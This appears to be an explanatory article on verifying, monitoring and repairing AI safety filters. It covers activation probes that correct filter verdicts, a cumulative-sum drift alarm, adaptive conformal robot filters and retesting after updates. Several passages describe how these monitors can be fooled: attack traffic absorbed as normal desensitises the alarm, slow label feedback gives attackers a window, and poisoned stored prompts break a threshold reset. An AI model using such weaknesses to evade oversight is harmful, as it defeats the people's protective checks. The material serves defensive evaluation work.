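Audits are slow because someone has to label the items. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Thiago Sandoval and Ufuk Topcu estimate the chance that each verdict contradicts the deployer's policy, without labelling the item. They use the estimates to correct verdicts and to detect changes in the traffic.

The estimates come from linear probes on the safety filter's own activations, not those of the model it guards. The filter began as a general language model, so its activations probably still contain information that isn't reflected in its verdicts. To train the probes, Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano as a judge to label examples under a written policy. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.838 on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 0.766 on the WildGuardMix dataset.

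Two probes estimate the chance that the filter's verdict is right, one for items it passes and the other for items it blocks. If the estimate is below 50%, the system reverses the verdict. The filter can err by passing a violation or by blocking a harmless item. These errors have different telltale signs, but a single linear probe would have to weigh the activations in the same way for both. Using two probes gave better agreement in all 60 paired comparisons.

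| Filter and dataset | Agreement with judge, before → after | Missed violations caught | False-block rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
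| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Agreement rose in all six pairs, but the largest gain depends heavily on how common violations are. Beaver had 78.7% agreement and a 1.8% false-block rate on PKU-SafeRLHF, so at least 19% of all the items were violations it had missed. On a platform where only 0.1% of items are violations, the same rise in false blocks would reduce agreement from about 98% to 91%. A team would have to recalibrate the probes on its own traffic before using them to reverse any verdicts.

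The probes also learn the judge's mistakes. When Sandoval and Topcu used the human labels as the standard instead, agreement rose in four pairs and fell in two. The larger drop was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%. The 98.7% may partly reflect memorization, because WildGuard's training data included part of this dataset.

The method looks more useful when a policy has changed. Under the judge's policy, an assistant committed a violation by agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contained nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had never been trained on that rule and caught a smaller share of these violations than of others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probes brought the share each model caught to within 1.8 percentage points of its share for the rules it had been trained on.

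### A cumulative-sum alarm

If many verdicts start to look doubtful, the traffic has probably changed. The monitor counts verdicts whose estimated chance of being right is below 50%, and those for which it is below 95%, separately for passes and blocks. It then applies a cumulative-sum test to each of the four counts, keeping a running total that rises with each verdict below the threshold and falls a little with each of the rest, but never drops below zero.

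Suppose 5% of passes are normally doubtful and the team wants to detect a rise to 10%. The total after item $t$ is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is $\ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693$ for a doubtful pass and $\ln(0.90/0.95) = -0.054$ for any other. Two doubtful passes in a row take the total from 0 to 1.39, and ten ordinary ones then bring it down to 0.85. At the normal rate, the total loses about 1.7 per 100 passes on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 10%, it gains about 2.1 per 100, and an alarm set at 5 goes off after roughly 240 passes. If the rate rises only to 7%, the total still tends to fall, so the monitor may not notice.

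Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3 with ten simulated campaigns, each from a category of harm they had left out of the probes' training. After 2,000 ordinary items, the campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000. They ran each campaign ten times, and the alarm went off in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%, after about 420 items from the campaign had arrived. A campaign that never exceeded 2% of traffic might not have set off the alarm.

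False alarms also occurred in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. At that rate, a service handling a million items a day would get eight or nine false alarms daily. It would need a stricter alarm, which would detect real campaigns later. A simpler monitor that tracked only the filter's own scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms. The main advantage of the probes is therefore that the team can retrain them quickly after an alarm.

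### Repairing the filter

After an alarm, the team needs fresh labels to find out whether agreement has fallen. If it calculates a new 95% bound every day for a year, it should expect about 18 to be wrong. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small number of recent labels to calculate an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. The bound then helps determine which repair is worth making.

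In Regime-Conditional Verification, each repair attempt retrains the probes on 300 fresh labels and tests them on a separate 300. The new probes pass if the share of violations caught and the false-block rate are each no more than five percentage points worse than before the campaign. Within four attempts, 79 of 100 episodes passed, 64 of them on the first, and the median number of labels used was 600. With all the labels available, 87 passed. For the rest, Sandoval and Topcu recommend retraining the filter itself.

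Some of the 79 episodes counted as repaired showed little or no improvement. The new probes caught more violations than the old ones in only 44 of them, and the median gain was 1.4 percentage points. The test was also imprecise, because the measured share of violations caught had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the tolerance. In the one episode where the filter was retrained, the old filter with new probes had failed the 300-label test but passed a test with 2,820 items.

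Repeated repairs can also make the monitor less sensitive. After each success, Sandoval and Topcu added the campaign to what the monitor treated as normal traffic. In two of five sequences of campaigns, a later campaign then caused no alarm. In one of those two, earlier attacks made up more than half of the "normal" traffic. The monitor can miss any change that leaves its four rates the same, so random audits have to continue even when it raises no alarm.

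The experiments covered only simulated campaigns of single-turn exchanges in English, and nobody adapted the attacks to avoid the alarm. The method also requires access to the filter's activations. When the probes received only the filter's score, the share of missed violations they caught fell in every pair, by 10 to 48 percentage points.

When the filter is retrained, most new labels come from escalated items, so the training data contain few examples of what the filter misses. Gao and colleagues at Pinterest therefore combined representative, uncertain and recent items, and rejected any batch whose violation rate or mix of scores differed too much from live traffic. Over six months of data, with each month's model tested on the next month, the average miss rate was 13.3% with this method and 17.7% with random representative batches. A retrained model must have its own silent run before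 release.

### Adapting the threshold of a control filter

A robot's filter can sometimes learn from its errors within a fraction of a second. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use these errors to adjust a learned reachability filter as it runs. The filter predicts a safety value $Q$ for the action the robot's ordinary controller proposes. If the value is too low, a backup controller takes over. One step later, the filter calculates a revised value $R$ from the new camera image. If $R$ is lower than $Q$, the filter overestimated the action's safety.

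The method, called adaptive conformal filtering, keeps a list of how over-optimistic past predictions were. It allows the proposed action only if $Q$ is at least $q_t + m$, where $m$ is a safety margin and $q_t$ is large enough to cover a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the list. An error occurs when a prediction is too optimistic by more than $q_t$. The method then updates $\alpha_t$ with a rule from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*:

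$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise.

In the car simulation, Huriot and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, and each step without one raises it by 0.01. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, two errors in a row reduce it to 0.12, so $q_t$ has to cover 88% of past over-optimism instead of 80%. That might raise the value an action needs from 0.4 to 0.6. Five errors in a row reduce $\alpha_t$ from 0.2 to zero, and the backup controller then takes over regardless of $Q$.

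Whatever happens to the traffic or the road, the error rate over $T$ steps is guaranteed to be within

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

of the target. With these settings and $\alpha_1 = 0.2$, that is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100.

This guarantee doesn't protect the robot at any particular moment. A robot may make 200 errors in 1,000 steps and still meet the target, even if most of the errors occur near obstacles. After a long run without errors, $\alpha_t$ can climb to about 1, and it could then take about 25 consecutive errors to force a switch to the backup controller. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that a method can meet a long-run target without using the data at all. For example, a forecaster who lists every possible outcome on four days out of five and no outcomes on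 the fifth is right 80% of the time.

The errors here are also differences between two of the filter's own estimates, so the filter records no error if it wrongly rates a state as safe both before and after the robot reaches it. Huriot and colleagues call the result a "soft safety guarantee".

It still worked better than a fixed threshold in tests. In a harder simulation, where a car had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images, the average number of steps rated unsafe fell from 140 to 36 per 1,000 with the target at 0.2. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either method, compared with 5.9 without a filter, so both filters made it much less useful.

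A content filter could apply the same update rule to audited items, but the labels would arrive hours or days later, so an attacker could exploit a weakness many times before the threshold changed.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

Adaptive filtering can respond only after errors occur, which is too late if the first error is a collapse. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe that avoids situations unlike those in its training data. In their example, they trained a world model on a simulated car that had never entered a certain dangerous area. The model predicted that a car driving into that area would jump to a safe place. An ordinary learned filter would act on that prediction and let the car continue.

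UNISafe trains several networks to predict what follows each action. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, just like a known crash, and plans to avoid it. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by applying conformal prediction to familiar recordings held out of training, so that few familiar situations exceed it.

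In a simulated test of UNISafe, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The arm failed in 41% of trials with no filter, 30% with the earlier filter by Nakamura and colleagues, and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the earlier filter, and more of its trials ran out of time (8% compared with 1%). UNISafe also reduced the number of collapsed towers when a real arm played Jenga.

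The calibration limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise unfamiliar ones. The networks may all make the same wrong prediction, and predictions can be wrong in familiar situations too. A content filter could likewise escalate messages on which several independently trained versions of it disagree. This would roughly resemble Goldwasser's defence but lack its guarantee.

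### When to retest

Some changes, most clearly a new version of the policy, call for a new test even if no alarm has gone off. When Pinterest updates its policy, experts relabel the existing test set before anyone modifies the filter or the judge, and the team then tests both against the new labels (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*).

Updating the guarded model matters most when the filter is a probe, because the probe then receives activations it was never trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying model without changing the probes. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes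 still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels. The stored prompts need protection, though. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful ones, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold also can't fix a probe that has become worse at ranking prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one small model to refuse harmful requests lowered the probes' ranking score by roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100. The team therefore needs to test the miss rate on labelled violations after every update.

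A new judge can change the measured disagreement even when the filter hasn't changed, because the judge's errors affect the measurement. Running the old and new judges on the same items shows how much of the change comes from the switch. Tian and colleagues also rerun an unchanged judge on an unchanged set of items, where any large difference points to a technical fault. They separately test the judge on newly collected items to see whether it can handle new content.

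The last trigger is a new group of users, such as people in another country or children on a service built for adults. If the group is small, a high miss rate within it barely changes the overall figures. The team should give the group its own silent run and audit sample, and send the group's traffic to the authority until the filter passes.
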